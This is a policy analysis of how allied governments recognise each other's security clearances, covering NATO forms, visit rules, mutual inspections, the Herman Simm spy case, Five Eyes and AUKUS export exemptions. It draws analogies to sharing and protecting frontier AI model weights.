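If the American office confirms that the company in Ohio holds a SECRET clearance, the Dutch ministry learns that US officials have judged the company fit to receive secrets at that level, that the company has accepted the duties of a cleared contractor, and that DCSA has the right to inspect it. The ministry does not learn when DCSA last visited. It would have to ask separately whether the plant can store the drawings or process them on its computers.

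A clearance is also no evidence that the company's secrets are still secret. The eligibility conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations cover the company's ownership, managers, conduct and ability to follow the rules, but do not include a search of its networks for intruders. Once DCSA has granted the clearance, it depends largely on the company to notice and report a theft. If a spy copied the Dutch drawings and nobody at the plant noticed, the clearance would remain valid. A reported theft need not end the clearance either, because the test for revocation is whether the company is able and willing to protect classified information in future.

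## How one state accepts another's clearances

DCSA's decision to clear the plant in Ohio does not bind the Dutch government. It is useful to the Dutch ministry only because the Netherlands has agreed to accept such decisions and officials on both sides have a routine for passing them on. People often call this reciprocity, but they use the word for three different things.

Recognition means one government accepts another's finding instead of making its own, as the Dutch ministry does when it relies on DCSA rather than sending inspectors. Equivalence means two governments treat their levels as matching, so Dutch officials know that an American SECRET clearance is high enough for drawings marked STG. GEHEIM. Strictly, reciprocity means each government recognises the other's findings, so an American customer could also rely on a Dutch clearance for a plant near Eindhoven.

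Two governments may agree that their SECRET levels match and still refuse each other's clearances, because one doubts how carefully the other inspects. A government may also recognise another's clearances without getting recognition in return. An ally with no frontier AI developers might accept this one-way arrangement, since it would want an American finding about a company in California but have no comparable company for the Americans to ask about.

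### Asking about a company

Authorities usually ask about a company's clearance on a one-page form called a facility security clearance information sheet. NATO includes the form in its 2015 directive on industrial security, which is probably still in force, because DKSI, Bulgaria's national security authority, lists it beside newer NATO texts. The directive covers NATO contracts and the radar contract is Dutch, but the form has boxes for national as well as NATO clearance levels, and authorities can use it for any question about a company's clearance.

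The ministry's buyers give their request to the Dutch industrial security office, which fills in the form and sends it to its American counterpart. The Dutch office ticks SECRET, and ticks two more boxes if the plant must store the drawings or process them on its computers. It adds the plant's name and address, the contract and any deadline. If the plant has no clearance, the same form can serve as a request to start the clearance process. Contractors may not use the form themselves.

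NATO expects an answer within five working days, or three in an urgent case. The details are normally unclassified, so the authorities can exchange the form electronically. A favourable reply about the Ohio plant would look roughly like this:

| Line in the reply | What the Dutch learn | What they do not see |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | The plant holds one up to SECRET | The investigation file, including anything about foreign owners |
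| Protection of material | The plant can protect documents up to SECRET | Inspection reports and uncorrected weaknesses |
| Computer systems | The plant has a system approved up to SECRET | The description of the system's controls |
| Expiry | Not applicable to a US clearance | The date of the last inspection |

The reply also has a space for remarks, which the American office can leave blank. The office could therefore send identical replies about a plant that got the top rating in its last security review and one that barely kept its clearance.

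Such a short answer is reasonable because the full file would contain private information about the plant's managers and a list of its weak points, which would be useful to a spy. A Dutch official who had to study it would also repeat much of the American investigation. But the ministry gets a conclusion without any of the evidence for it. An ally that asked in this way about an AI developer's computers would get only a yes or no and a level.

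### After the reply

If the reply is satisfactory, the ministry can award the contract. It attaches a security aspects letter, which sets out the contractor's security duties and includes a checklist of the classified parts of the work. The checklist might classify the radar's range as SECRET and leave the shape of its housing unclassified. Under NATO's model letter, the contractor must confirm that it understands the terms, keep a record of the cleared staff on the project, and copy as little classified material as it can. If the contractor breaks the terms, the customer may end the contract without reimbursing it.

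On the reply form, the American office commits to telling the Dutch if the clearance ends early or any of the listed details change. NATO also requires an authority that changes or withdraws a clearance to notify "at once" every authority to which it has confirmed that clearance. The contract must also let the customer pull out if the company loses its clearance. The Dutch would probably not hear about a poor inspection that left the clearance in place, because nothing on the form would change.

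Suppose the Ohio company wants an Italian firm to make the antenna, and the Dutch consent. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance for American contractors, requires all clearance checks to go from government to government, so the company cannot just ask the firm for a copy of its clearance. The company needs an export authorisation before it negotiates. It then gives DCSA the firm's name, address and security contact, the clearance level it needs and the reason for asking, and DCSA gets the answer from the Italian authorities. The company must repeat the check every year, which gives it some protection if the Italians forget to report a change.

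The Dutch ministry now depends on an Italian finding as well as an American one, and DCSA may know no more about the Italian firm than what is ticked on a form. NATO tries to control such chains on its own programmes. Under its model letter, a contractor needs approval from the programme office and its security authority before it opens negotiations with a subcontractor that might see secrets. The programme office keeps a list of the main contractors that hold information at CONFIDENTIAL or above, and each of them keeps a list of its subcontractors. These lists give officials a place to start looking if something leaks.

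### Confirming a person's clearance

NATO members still investigate their own nationals, as they did under the 1974 rules, and NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) sets minimum periods for the inquiries to cover. They must cover at least the last five years for SECRET and the last ten for COSMIC TOP SECRET, NATO's highest level. The ten years can be reduced to seven if investigators also conduct interviews. The period is shorter for people who turned 18 within it. These minimums make recognition easier because the Dutch, for example, know roughly what checks an American clearance required without reading the file.

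The other government receives a short certificate with the person's name, date and place of birth, the clearance's level and expiry date, and the government that granted it. Investigators also look at debts, drinking and vulnerable relatives, and they may clear someone who is in debt if they have no other doubts about the person's loyalty and reliability. None of this appears on the certificate. The certificate normally goes through official channels, and the person may carry it by hand only in exceptional circumstances, presumably to make forgery harder.

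If the home government suspends, revokes or alters a clearance, it must inform everyone who received a confirmation. NATO's industrial rules also require the host country to report worrying information about a clearance holder to the home government immediately. If American officials learned something worrying about a Dutch engineer working in Ohio, for example, they would have to tell the Dutch authority so that it could decide whether she should keep her clearance.

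As a fallback, NATO lets a host country clear another member's citizen itself if national law permits it and the person has lived in the host country for at least five consecutive years. This suits long-term residents because the host may know more about them than their home country does. The host checks its own records and asks the home country for an assurance that it knows of nothing against the person. If the person has several nationalities, the host should, where appropriate, seek assurances from the other countries as well. A clearance granted this way does not cover work at COSMIC TOP SECRET.

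### Visits and loans

A Dutch official with a valid clearance still needs approval to visit the site in Ohio and see the SECRET drawings. Her security officer fills in a request for visit, another standard form, which lists the site, the dates, the purpose, the highest level of information she expects to see, and her passport and clearance details. The form is normally unclassified, so the description of the purpose must not reveal classified information. The Dutch authority certifies her clearance and sends the request to the American authority, which can refuse it on national security grounds even if everything is in order.

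Under NATO's procedure, the host authority must receive the request a set number of working days before the visit. The 2015 directive lists seven for Denmark, ten for the Netherlands, 20 for Germany and 25 for Poland. One request can cover repeated visits, normally for as long as the project lasts, but never for longer than the visitor's clearance is valid. If the request covers more than a year, the authorities may review it annually.

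Emergency visits skip the waiting period. They are meant for cases such as a short-notice invitation to a contract negotiation, or a visit needed to prevent a large financial loss. The visitor's security officer first gets the host's provisional agreement, for example by telephone, and then explains the urgency on the form. If the authorities trust the arrangements on a project, they can let the two plants' security officers organise visits directly, up to NATO SECRET if national rules allow it.

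Staff on loan need a fresh confirmation of their clearance. If a plant in the Netherlands lends a cleared employee to a partner's plant in Germany for a NATO project, the Dutch plant sends proof of his clearance through the two national authorities. The German plant needs this proof even if he already does the same work at home. The confirmation puts the German authority on the list of those the Dutch must notify if he later loses his clearance.

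### Staff from other countries

NATO members may give citizens of non-member states access to information up to NATO SECRET. The authority in the country where the company is located uses the alliance's personnel rules to decide whether each person is suitable.

The United States is stricter about its own secrets. According to DCSA, people who are not US citizens do not qualify for a security clearance. They can get only a Limited Access Authorization, which goes no higher than SECRET and covers one programme or project. DCSA cancels it when the work ends. If the holder sees classified information outside its scope, officials treat that as a compromise, a term they also use for leaks.

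To apply, the company first needs an official decision that the information may be disclosed to the person, or an export licence. A senior official responsible for the contract must endorse the request, and DCSA must have a copy of the company's plan for controlling the technology before it grants access. The applicant then goes through a Tier 5 investigation, even though the authorisation stops at SECRET. Anyone who has lived abroad in the past ten years may have to complete extra forms for those countries.

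These rules apply to allies too. If a Dutch engineer with a Dutch SECRET clearance took a job in Ohio and needed access to American secrets, her certificate would support her application, but the Americans would still investigate her. If she worked on a NATO contract, a NATO clearance certificate from her government would be enough for access to NATO information, once DCSA had received it through official channels and her employer had briefed her.

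An authorisation does not override originator control either, so its holder would still need written Dutch consent to see the Dutch drawings.

### The gap at RESTRICTED

Most of this procedure does not apply at the lowest classification level, RESTRICTED, for which NATO requires neither a facility clearance nor a personnel clearance. Staff must only have a need to know, receive a security briefing and sign an acknowledgement of their duties. In NATO's 2015 list, nine of the 28 members nevertheless required companies to hold a clearance at this level, including the United States and, for military contracts only, the Netherlands. Canada, Denmark, Luxembourg and Turkey also required personnel clearances.

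The difference could easily shut out foreign bidders. A British company may have no clearance to show a Dutch buyer because Britain does not require one. The UK government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020) confirms that, for RESTRICTED information, British contractors need no facility clearance and British nationals need no personnel clearance. NATO therefore bars its members from using their national rules to put "additional obligations" on other members or their contractors. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on Industrial Security* (2016) contain the same rule for EU information and add that states with national clearance requirements may not use them to exclude bidders from states that have none.

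Where national law gives the country's security authority no role in checking companies at the RESTRICTED level, NATO leaves the checking to the customer. The standard contract clause lets the customer's representatives audit the company's premises and procedures. A Dutch customer could therefore have a right to inspect a British firm that held RESTRICTED papers under a NATO contract, although Dutch officials have no such right over SECRET drawings in Ohio.

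If national law allows it, a contractor can also approve its own computers. It checks its system against NATO's minimum requirements, such as passwords of at least nine characters and regularly updated virus detection, and gives the customer a written statement that the system complies. This is an attestation, because the customer relies on the company's word unless the customer uses its right to audit. An AI developer with no clearance could in principle offer an ally a similar promise. But NATO accepts such promises only for the secrets whose loss would do the least harm, and the weights of a dangerous model would hardly be among them.

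### The people behind the forms

Accepting another state's clearances would be much slower if every pair of governments had its own paperwork. In 1986 the Pentagon began working with security officials from every NATO member except Iceland on common procedures for joint weapons programmes that NATO did not manage itself. Their committee, the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group, met regularly to draft procedures, and once a year senior security officials from each country decided which to adopt.

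The group produced at least a dozen numbered documents. They include a clearance information sheet, a visit request, rules for RESTRICTED material, instructions for carrying secret papers by hand, and a template for a project's security instructions. Governments can use them in bilateral projects and, with some changes, in projects with countries outside NATO.

These documents are non-binding guides, and officials may not cite them in a contract or agreement as if they were official texts. Each government involved has to agree to use a procedure, and can adapt it to the project. Their non-binding status is a weakness, but it probably also helped officials settle on a form without negotiating a treaty. A shared form for AI developers could spread in the same way, though it would be of little use until an authority in each country had the power to inspect developers and fill in the form truthfully.

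The EU has parallel rules for its own classified information. They govern contracts that the secretariat of the Council of the European Union awards, and member states are supposed to use them as a benchmark for their own rules. The Council uses the same kind of information sheet and lets authorities change its design but not its content. The authorities have ten working days to reply, twice as long as under NATO's rules. Visit requests should generally arrive 15 working days before the visit, and can count as approved if nobody has objected by five working days before it.

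The EU also makes recognition depend on a prior agreement between governments. A company from outside the EU, however good its own security, can win a classified contract from the Council's secretariat only if its home state has a security agreement with the EU or an administrative arrangement with the secretariat. The agreement or arrangement must cover industrial security.

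## Who checks the authorities that vouch for companies

The Dutch ministry accepts the American reply about the plant in Ohio because it trusts the office that sent it. If that office were careless, understaffed or infiltrated by a spy, its replies would look the same. Allies therefore check each other's authorities. NATO inspects its members and the non-members it shares secrets with, and the United States sends teams to governments that receive its military information.

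### NATO's inspectors

The NATO Office of Security checks the authorities that vouch for companies, under Enclosure B of the alliance's security policy. It periodically inspects the systems that members use to protect NATO information, advises members on security, and coordinates the investigation if information leaks. It reports to the Secretary General, the chair of the Military Committee (NATO's senior military body), and the Security Committee, where officials from the member states sit. Some of the people who receive a critical report may therefore work for the authority it concerns.

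These inspections cover a country's system as a whole, and the country itself is responsible for checking individual sites. At least every 24 months, each member must inspect the organisations that hold COSMIC TOP SECRET information or the nuclear information that NATO marks ATOMAL. NATO's inspectors can easily confirm that a member does this by looking for recent inspection reports in the authority's files, but it is harder to tell whether those inspections were any good. The 24-month rule also would not cover the Ohio plant if it held NATO documents only up to SECRET.

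NATO is stricter with non-members than with members. It must certify a non-member's security agreement before anyone releases information under it, and surveys follow at least every two years. A member already has NATO's secrets when inspectors arrive. If the inspectors found serious weaknesses, the alliance might have to cut off a government that takes part in its decisions, which would be far more awkward than delaying a release to a non-member.

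The public record of these inspections doesn't show how many sites a team visits, who chooses them, how often a member does badly or what happens if it does. The NATO CI COE, a training centre for counterintelligence, did publish a notice about a visit by the office's director, Galen Nace, but this was a courtesy call with a briefing on the centre's courses and discussions on "reinforcing mutual trust". There is a good reason for the secrecy, since a full report would list an ally's weak points. But it means that a parliament, or a company whose secrets are at stake, has to take the results on trust.

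### American surveys of foreign governments

The United States publishes somewhat more about its own checks. Under the Arms Export Control Act, a government that receives controlled American weapons must agree to give them and related information substantially the same protection as the United States does. DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a textbook from the Pentagon's university for officials who handle arms sales and military aid, explains how the US government checks these commitments.

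The National Disclosure Policy Committee, which brings together the State Department, the Pentagon and the armed services, sends teams to foreign governments and their defence industries. The teams assess whether a country can protect American military secrets and intends to do so. They review how it vets people, controls documents, supervises companies and guards buildings, and they ask the local US embassy for its views.

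In the 1990s, at least, survey teams mainly talked with the host's security officials. They asked what had changed since the last visit and traced how documents travelled from the national level down to their users. The committee also asked US intelligence agencies for their own assessments of foreign security programmes, so it did not depend entirely on what the hosts chose to show.

A survey's results can affect what information a country receives. A classified annex to US disclosure policy lists the highest level of information each country may receive in each category, and the committee may change a country's entry after a survey. A satisfactory survey may also lead to a security agreement. According to DSCU, the United States has such agreements with about 72 countries.

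An ally that does badly in a security survey can still receive American secrets. Before releasing classified military information, American officials must normally be satisfied that the recipient will protect it properly. If they are not, they must refuse or obtain an exception from the committee, the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary. American officials could therefore knowingly send secrets to an ally with poor security if they badly wanted it to have a particular weapon.

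The committee also needs good information to make good decisions. GAO's *Defense Trade* (2003), an audit of how the government decides on weapons transfers, was subtitled "Better Information Needed to Support Decisions Affecting Proposed Weapons Transfers".

Security agreements are reciprocal, so partners may also send teams to the United States. The Dutch government, for example, has had the right to send experts since 1981. It can use that right to examine the American office, though a small country probably has few specialists to spare.

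### Herman Simm

Herman Simm, who headed Estonia's national security authority from June 2004 to November 2006, was a Russian spy. He had been a Soviet police officer and an informant for the KGB, the Soviet security service. According to the Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008*, he joined the Defence Ministry in August 1995, after losing his job as head of the national police. That same year he agreed to work for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In 1996 the ministry put him in charge of a unit that looked after state secrets, and in 2001 it made him head of its department for protecting them. He took over the national security authority soon after Estonia joined NATO in the spring of 2004.

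The authority exchanged secret documents with other governments, NATO and the EU, and it issued the certificates that Estonian officials needed to read them. An ally would have relied on Simm's office to confirm an Estonian's clearance, and would probably have sent any warning about an Estonian official to the same office.

Simm also handled clearances for military, security and intelligence staff, and the Russians wanted him to identify people they might recruit, according to the Estonian diaspora site eesti.ca. Vetting files, which note personal weaknesses such as debt, would have helped him do this.

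The Estonian Security Police established that Simm had collected at least these classified documents for the SVR:

| Level | Estonian documents | Documents from other states and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| RESTRICTED | 4 | 82 |
| CONFIDENTIAL | 1 | 247 |
| SECRET | 19 | 33 |

Estonia's partners had supplied 362 of the 386 documents, so they bore much of the loss. Simm also collected at least 2,908 internal documents that were not state secrets, on subjects such as defence policy and communications systems.

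Estimates of the damage differ widely. *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009) reports that Raivo Aeg, the head of the Security Police, told Estonian television that there had been "no irreversible catastrophe" and that nobody would have to rebuild any system from scratch. But according to Spiegel Online's *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy*, a classified 141-page NATO report described Simm as the most damaging spy in the alliance's history. He had access to most of the classified NATO documents that Estonia received, and NATO believed he had passed on thousands of them.

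Part of the gap may exist because the Estonian figures are the minimum that investigators could establish, while NATO had to consider everything Simm might have taken. The Security Police also had some interest in a low estimate, because they had vetted him.

### What the checks missed

Before Estonia joined NATO, experts checked its system for protecting state secrets and concluded that it met the alliance's requirements. Simm was probably running an important part of that system at the time. The experts may still have been right about what they examined, since Estonia could have had suitable laws, safes and document registers while the official in charge copied the documents for Moscow. There seems to be no public record of whether NATO inspected the country again while he ran the authority.

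Estonia's own vetting missed him too. When the ministry hired him, the law gave the Security Police ten days to check him, and they found no reason to refuse him. Later checks, made while he was spying, also found nothing. NATO now requires an inquiry into the previous ten years for COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance. If that inquiry had been done in 1995, it would have covered most of his time as a KGB informant. Even so, investigators might have found nothing, because no lists of the KGB's officers or agents had survived in Estonia.

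His money was a better clue. Simm owned about half a dozen properties, collected expensive paintings and took frequent holidays, and Lobjakas noted that none of this had led the authorities to ask questions earlier. Investigators could prove that the Russians had paid him 1.3 million kroons, or roughly $100,000. A foreign inspector would hardly have examined the finances of the official hosting the visit, but could have asked whether anyone in Estonia did, and whether anyone outside Simm's department reviewed his work.

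Counterintelligence officers eventually caught Simm. The Estonian Security Police opened a criminal case on 26 May 2008, kept him under surveillance over the summer and detained him on 19 September. He confessed at once, and in February 2009 a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. In their public account, the Security Police credited their own counterintelligence work and help from foreign partners. They also thanked people who had reported approaches by Simm's handler, a Russian officer posing as a Portuguese citizen. They did not reveal what first made them suspect Simm, and they did not credit any NATO inspection.

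The Irish Times' *Estonian spy jailed for passing information to Russia* quotes Mati Raidma, who headed the Estonian parliament's defence committee, as calling it a good sign that "our processes worked well to find him". But those processes found him 13 years after he began spying and almost two years after he had left the authority.

Withers (2008) reported in *Defense Ministry pressured as US investigates Simm* that NATO flew its own investigators to Tallinn that autumn. When Lobjakas wrote about the case the following March, NATO had still not published the investigators' findings, and its officials declined to comment. The Security Police promised to secure "the weak points of NATO security systems in Estonia", without naming them. NATO does not appear to have announced any change to its inspections of members because of Simm.

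The case probably changed how much allies shared more than it changed how they inspected each other. The countries with the largest intelligence services already filtered what they gave NATO, and Lobjakas expected the case to reinforce some older members' doubts about the newer ones. These governments could protect their most sensitive information by withholding it, whatever an inspection report concluded about Estonia.

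### From a national system to one plant

A Dutch team sent to the United States to examine the office that vouches for the Ohio plant could find out whether inspectors have the legal power to enter plants, how they reach their decisions and how far behind schedule they are. It could also compare some of their reports with what it saw at the plants concerned. Much of this would help the ministry decide how far to rely on American clearances in general. GAO's audit of DCSA's overdue reviews has already made some of this information public, so allies can use it even when they aren't allowed to read a NATO inspection report.

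A visit to the American authority would reveal much less about the Ohio plant. If the Dutch team chose ten of the roughly 12,500 cleared facilities at random, the plant would have one chance in 1,250 of being among them. The ten visits would still be a good test for widespread problems. If half of all facilities had a serious weakness that the team could recognise, the chance of picking ten sound ones would be about one in a thousand (0.5^10). But if only one facility in twenty had the weakness, the chance would be about 60 percent (0.95^10). The team would then probably give a favourable report, even though more than 600 facilities had the weakness and the Ohio plant could be one of them.

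The choice of sites would probably not be random either. The American government would help arrange the visit and would have good reason to suggest well-run plants. The Dutch could ask to see the Ohio plant in particular, but they would need American approval, and the plant's managers would know when they were coming.

There are so few frontier AI developers that a visiting team could ask how the host government had inspected each one, and might even visit them all. The team would need specialists who could judge the developers' computer systems, and those systems could change a great deal in the two years that NATO allows between surveys of outsiders. The team would also struggle to discover that someone like Simm was running the authority, so the ally would still depend on the host country's counterintelligence service to catch him.

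## Degrees of trust among allies

Dutch teams can examine the American security office only occasionally, and American teams face similar limits when they visit The Hague. Governments still share information, but how much they share depends on the ally. For example, an American radar maker can send many of its designs to an approved company in Britain without an export licence, but it would generally need one to send them to a company in the Netherlands, even though both countries are in NATO.

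Allies trust one another to different degrees, but the groups that reflect this trust only partly overlap. Australia and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes, the closest intelligence-sharing group, but not to NATO, while the Netherlands belongs to NATO but not to the Five Eyes.

### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their agencies share signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The group grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War. A 1946 agreement between those two countries made sharing the default, and a partner had to ask for an exclusion to withhold anything. By contrast, the security agreements behind the Dutch radar contract protect whatever a government sends but don't require it to send anything.

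There is little public evidence of how the Five Eyes countries check each other's security. Their agencies have worked together for decades and post staff to each other's offices, so they probably notice careless habits sooner than an inspection team that visits every two years, though they would not necessarily notice a spy like Herman Simm.

### AUKUS and the licence exemption

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS defence partnership in 2021, at first mainly to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations soon became an obstacle for companies in the three countries. Under these rules, a company normally needs a licence to export weapons, technical data about them or related services.

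Congress authorised an exemption for the two partners, and the U.S. Department of State (2024) put it into effect on 1 September 2024. The final version, the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), followed on 30 December 2025. A company can now skip the licence if its transfer meets these main conditions:

- Both sides are eligible. American companies must be registered with the State Department, and British and Australian companies must have become "Authorized Users" by accepting its terms.
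- The transfer takes place within the physical territory of the three countries.
- The technology is not on the Excluded Technology List, which names the items that still need a licence.

By the end of 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorized Users. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), British and Australian national government departments also qualify, even if they are not on the State Department's list.

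The exemption also covers classified transfers. A British or Australian employee with a second nationality can receive classified items if one of the three governments has cleared that person to the equivalent of SECRET or above. The United States therefore accepts a British or Australian clearance for someone who may also be a citizen of a country outside the partnership. According to Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*, a law firm's summary of the 2024 rule, the department also stopped requiring a certificate in which the recipient of classified items or major military equipment promises not to pass them on.

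American officials rely on the partners' own security rules for much of this. When a commenter asked how Australian companies would have to handle the technical data they received, the U.S. Department of State answered that it could not give an opinion on laws outside its jurisdiction. It added that the exemption leaves all other American legal requirements in place, so a company sending classified drawings to Bristol does not need to apply for a licence but must still follow the rules for protecting them.

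The department keeps much tighter control over where the technology goes next. The Bristol company needs US approval to send the Netherlands an American component or a product made from American technical data. One commenter proposed a general licence that would let Britain or Australia decide for itself whether to pass unclassified items to other allies, such as NATO or Five Eyes partners. The department refused. Although the United States trusts Britain with the technology, it does not trust Britain to decide which other countries should receive it, even when the United States trusts those countries itself.

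The final rule loosened the restriction on territory. Several commenters wanted the exemption to follow troops and their suppliers abroad, but the law behind it covers only the three countries. The department instead created a separate exemption, with its own conditions, for moving equipment in support of the three countries' armed forces. The 2025 rule did not make more technologies eligible, according to DLA Piper, although the department had shortened the list of exclusions in 2024, before the exemption took effect.

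Canada, a Five Eyes partner and NATO member, is not part of the exemption but has an older one under a different legal authority. When a commenter asked for equal treatment, the U.S. Department of State replied that Congress had not included Canada in the new law. Canadian companies can still use a faster licensing procedure, which sets a limit of 30 days for applications connected with agreements between governments and 45 days for others.

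Trust under AUKUS therefore depends on the company, the place and the technology, not just the country. Governments could copy this design for AI by approving developers and listing the models too dangerous to share freely. But the weights an ally worried about most would probably be on that list, so the exemption would be of little use for them.

### Owners from the Technology and Industrial Base

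AUKUS makes it easier to send technology abroad. A separate American rule makes it easier for companies from close allies to own cleared businesses in the United States. The rule applies to the National Technology and Industrial Base, a legal grouping of companies and organisations in the Five Eyes countries.

If a British group controls the company in Ohio, the company may hold its clearance under a special security agreement. It would once have needed the extra national-interest finding to see "proscribed information", the American term for five especially sensitive kinds of material:

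- information classified TOP SECRET
- communications security information, which includes cryptographic material
- Restricted Data, which concerns nuclear weapons and related atomic energy matters
- sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources, methods and analysis
- information from special access programmes, which have stricter controls than ordinary classified work

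For three of these kinds, the agency that controlled the information also had to agree to the finding: the National Security Agency for communications security information, the Department of Energy for Restricted Data, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for compartmented information. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018) gave each agency 30 days to respond and let a company start on one kind of material while waiting for permission to see another.

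Companies, industry groups and law firms had strongly recommended abolishing the findings. The office refused because officials had to weigh factors specific to each kind of information. It also refused to presume approval for companies with good records, citing the risk to national security.

Congress then abolished the requirement for owners in the allied countries. The change took effect on 1 October 2020, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The Pentagon had first tested the change in the summer of 2019, when it waived the finding for 20 contractors, but only for the kinds of information under its own control. Each contractor had a record of complying with the security rules and had previously been approved for such information.

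The law requires the company's ultimate parent and every parent in between to be located in one of the countries in the group. An American subsidiary of a British company could qualify, but not if the British company owned it through a Dutch holding company. A subsidiary of a Dutch company would still need the finding, however good its record.

A company that qualifies must still meet all the other conditions of its clearance. The Pentagon said the change was meant to avoid expensive delays to contracts. That is a fair reason if officials making the findings rarely discovered anything the clearance process had missed, but the rule includes no figures on how often they had refused to issue a finding.

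### What NATO membership leaves closed

Cleared officials from NATO countries who have a need to know can normally read the alliance's documents, whichever member supplied them, but NATO membership does not give them access to every kind of document.

NATO puts some information into special categories with their own rules. ATOMAL covers nuclear information that the United States and Britain provide to the alliance, BOHEMIA covers communications intelligence, and CRYPTO covers cryptographic material. NATO's standard certificate for a person's clearance must list any special category it covers, so a certificate for COSMIC TOP SECRET alone does not give its holder access to ATOMAL documents. A clearance for ATOMAL must also meet the requirements in the security annex of a separate 1964 document.

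These divisions limit the damage when a member proves less reliable than its allies thought. They also let a government contribute especially sensitive material to NATO without relying entirely on the general rules. The American agencies that control nuclear, cryptographic and intelligence information impose similar divisions at home, where even an American company needs more than an ordinary clearance to see some of it.

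### Outsiders on a member's staff

Some people from outside the alliance work inside a member's armed forces or government. An Australian officer might serve as a full member of a British military staff, for example, and need NATO documents for an operation. Britain can give him access if its security authority is satisfied on four points:

1. Britain is willing to share its own secrets of a similar type and level with Australia.
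2. The officer's clearance rests on checks at least as rigorous as those for a NATO national.
3. Britain has enough legal control over him to hold him responsible for mishandling documents.
4. He gets no access to ATOMAL or other special categories.

The first condition prevents a member from being more generous with the alliance's information than with its own. NATO cannot easily judge how far Britain trusts Australia, but it can ask whether Britain takes the same risk with its own secrets. The test would work less well for a member that had few secrets to lose.

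Canadian permanent residents do not have to meet these conditions, because NATO treats them as nationals of a member state. Under the stricter American rules, permanent residents from third countries need Dutch consent to see Dutch secrets.

NATO also accepts greater risks when it has no good alternative. A headquarters may use an interpreter from a non-member state who has no suitable clearance, even for specific documents at COSMIC TOP SECRET, if the work requires a native speaker and the person is essential. A senior official must authorise this based on a written justification, and the interpreter may use only computers reserved for that work. In wartime or an emergency, members and the heads of NATO bodies may authorise access in writing for a person without the right clearance if it is absolutely necessary and they have no reasonable doubts about the person's loyalty. The security office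 keeps a record of each such case, which would at least help investigators after a leak.

### Countries outside the alliance

A non-NATO country's access normally depends on a certified security agreement and the regular surveys that follow it. Even then, the country receives only what NATO and the originator agree to release.

NATO's 2020 security policy names a group of seven non-members: Australia, Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. All were close partners with long-established Western governments, and the five European states had traditionally stayed out of military alliances. NATO's list of official partners is much longer and includes Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and Qatar, as well as Russia and Belarus, which are each marked with an asterisk. Partner status is therefore a poor guide to what secrets a country may receive.

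A country without a certified agreement can give NATO a security assurance, a written promise to protect information for one activity and a limited time. If such a country sent a field hospital to a NATO operation for four months, its doctors might need classified details of evacuation routes during that time. The assurance could cover those details without giving the country access to the operation's other plans or to information about the next operation.

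The most limited grade requires one member to sponsor a country, again for one activity and a limited time. If Norway sponsored the country with the field hospital, the other allies would rely largely on Norway's opinion of it. This makes sense when one member knows a country well and the rest of the alliance does not. But a sponsor may want the country's help badly enough to overlook weak security, and a leak would harm the other allies too.

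When NATO relies on assurances and sponsorship, it has less evidence of how a country protects documents, so it limits the possible loss by releasing fewer of them and for less time. The time limit helps only partly, because a government that has read evacuation routes, for example, will still know them after the operation ends. Such a limit would be almost useless for model weights, since a recipient could secretly keep a copy and go on running it.

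### How Finland and Sweden moved up

Two of the seven non-members, Finland and Sweden, have since joined the alliance. Both applied after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Finland became a member in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024 (Ålander, *Towards a New NATO*, 2026).

Finland still had legal work to do after it joined NATO. In August 2023 its government issued a decree, *Valtioneuvoston asetus tietoturvallisuudesta Pohjois-Atlantin sopimuksen osapuolten välillä tehdystä sopimuksesta ja turvallisuussäännöistä* (2023), on the 1997 security agreement and the rules under it, as NATO had revised them in November 2020. Finland thus took on rules that the existing members had written, though it can now help to change them.

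Neither country necessarily had much better safes or vetting on the day it joined. Both had been close partners for years, and the invasion changed their view of neutrality more than their security arrangements. A country can therefore rise to a higher grade mainly because its political commitments have changed, as long as its security is already good enough. An ally with excellent security but no political case for membership would stay at its current grade.

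Four neutral states remain outside NATO: Austria, Ireland, Switzerland and Malta, which was not one of the seven. The Austrian institute oiip's *Navigating neutrality* (2025) warns that they risk being sidelined while the alliance concentrates on collective defence. They could also get less access to NATO information if fewer joint activities require it, even if they protect it as well as before.

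| Grade | Instrument | Who verifies | What is withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Intelligence agreements, beginning in 1946 | Mostly the agencies themselves | Whatever the partners agree to exclude |
| AUKUS | US export-licence exemption, from 2024 | The State Department controls eligibility; each government supervises its own companies | Licence-free access to excluded technologies; onward transfer without US approval |
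| Technology and Industrial Base | US law removing the national-interest finding, from 2020 | DCSA clears and inspects the American subsidiary | Anything outside the subsidiary's clearance and need to know |
| NATO members | 1997 agreement and NATO security policy | National authorities and the NATO Office of Security | ATOMAL, BOHEMIA and CRYPTO material, without separate authorisation |
| Non-members with a certified agreement | Security agreement with NATO | NATO, with surveys at least every two years | Anything NATO or the originator has not released |
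| Non-members with an assurance | Written promise for one activity and a limited time | Mainly the country itself | Anything the activity does not require |
| Sponsored non-members | One member's backing for one activity and a limited time | Mainly the sponsor | Anything the activity does not require |

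## Cyber certificates that allies do not readily accept

Dutch and American officials accept each other's clearances under agreements that cover classified information, but much of what defence companies hold is unclassified. Suppose a Dutch plant makes a bracket for an American radar. The drawing gives the bracket's dimensions, alloy and heat treatment. It would help anyone trying to copy the radar, but the Pentagon has not classified it, and the plant may well keep it on the same network as its payroll. The Pentagon would learn little about that network from a Dutch facility clearance, because authorities approve a company's computers separately, and only for classified work.

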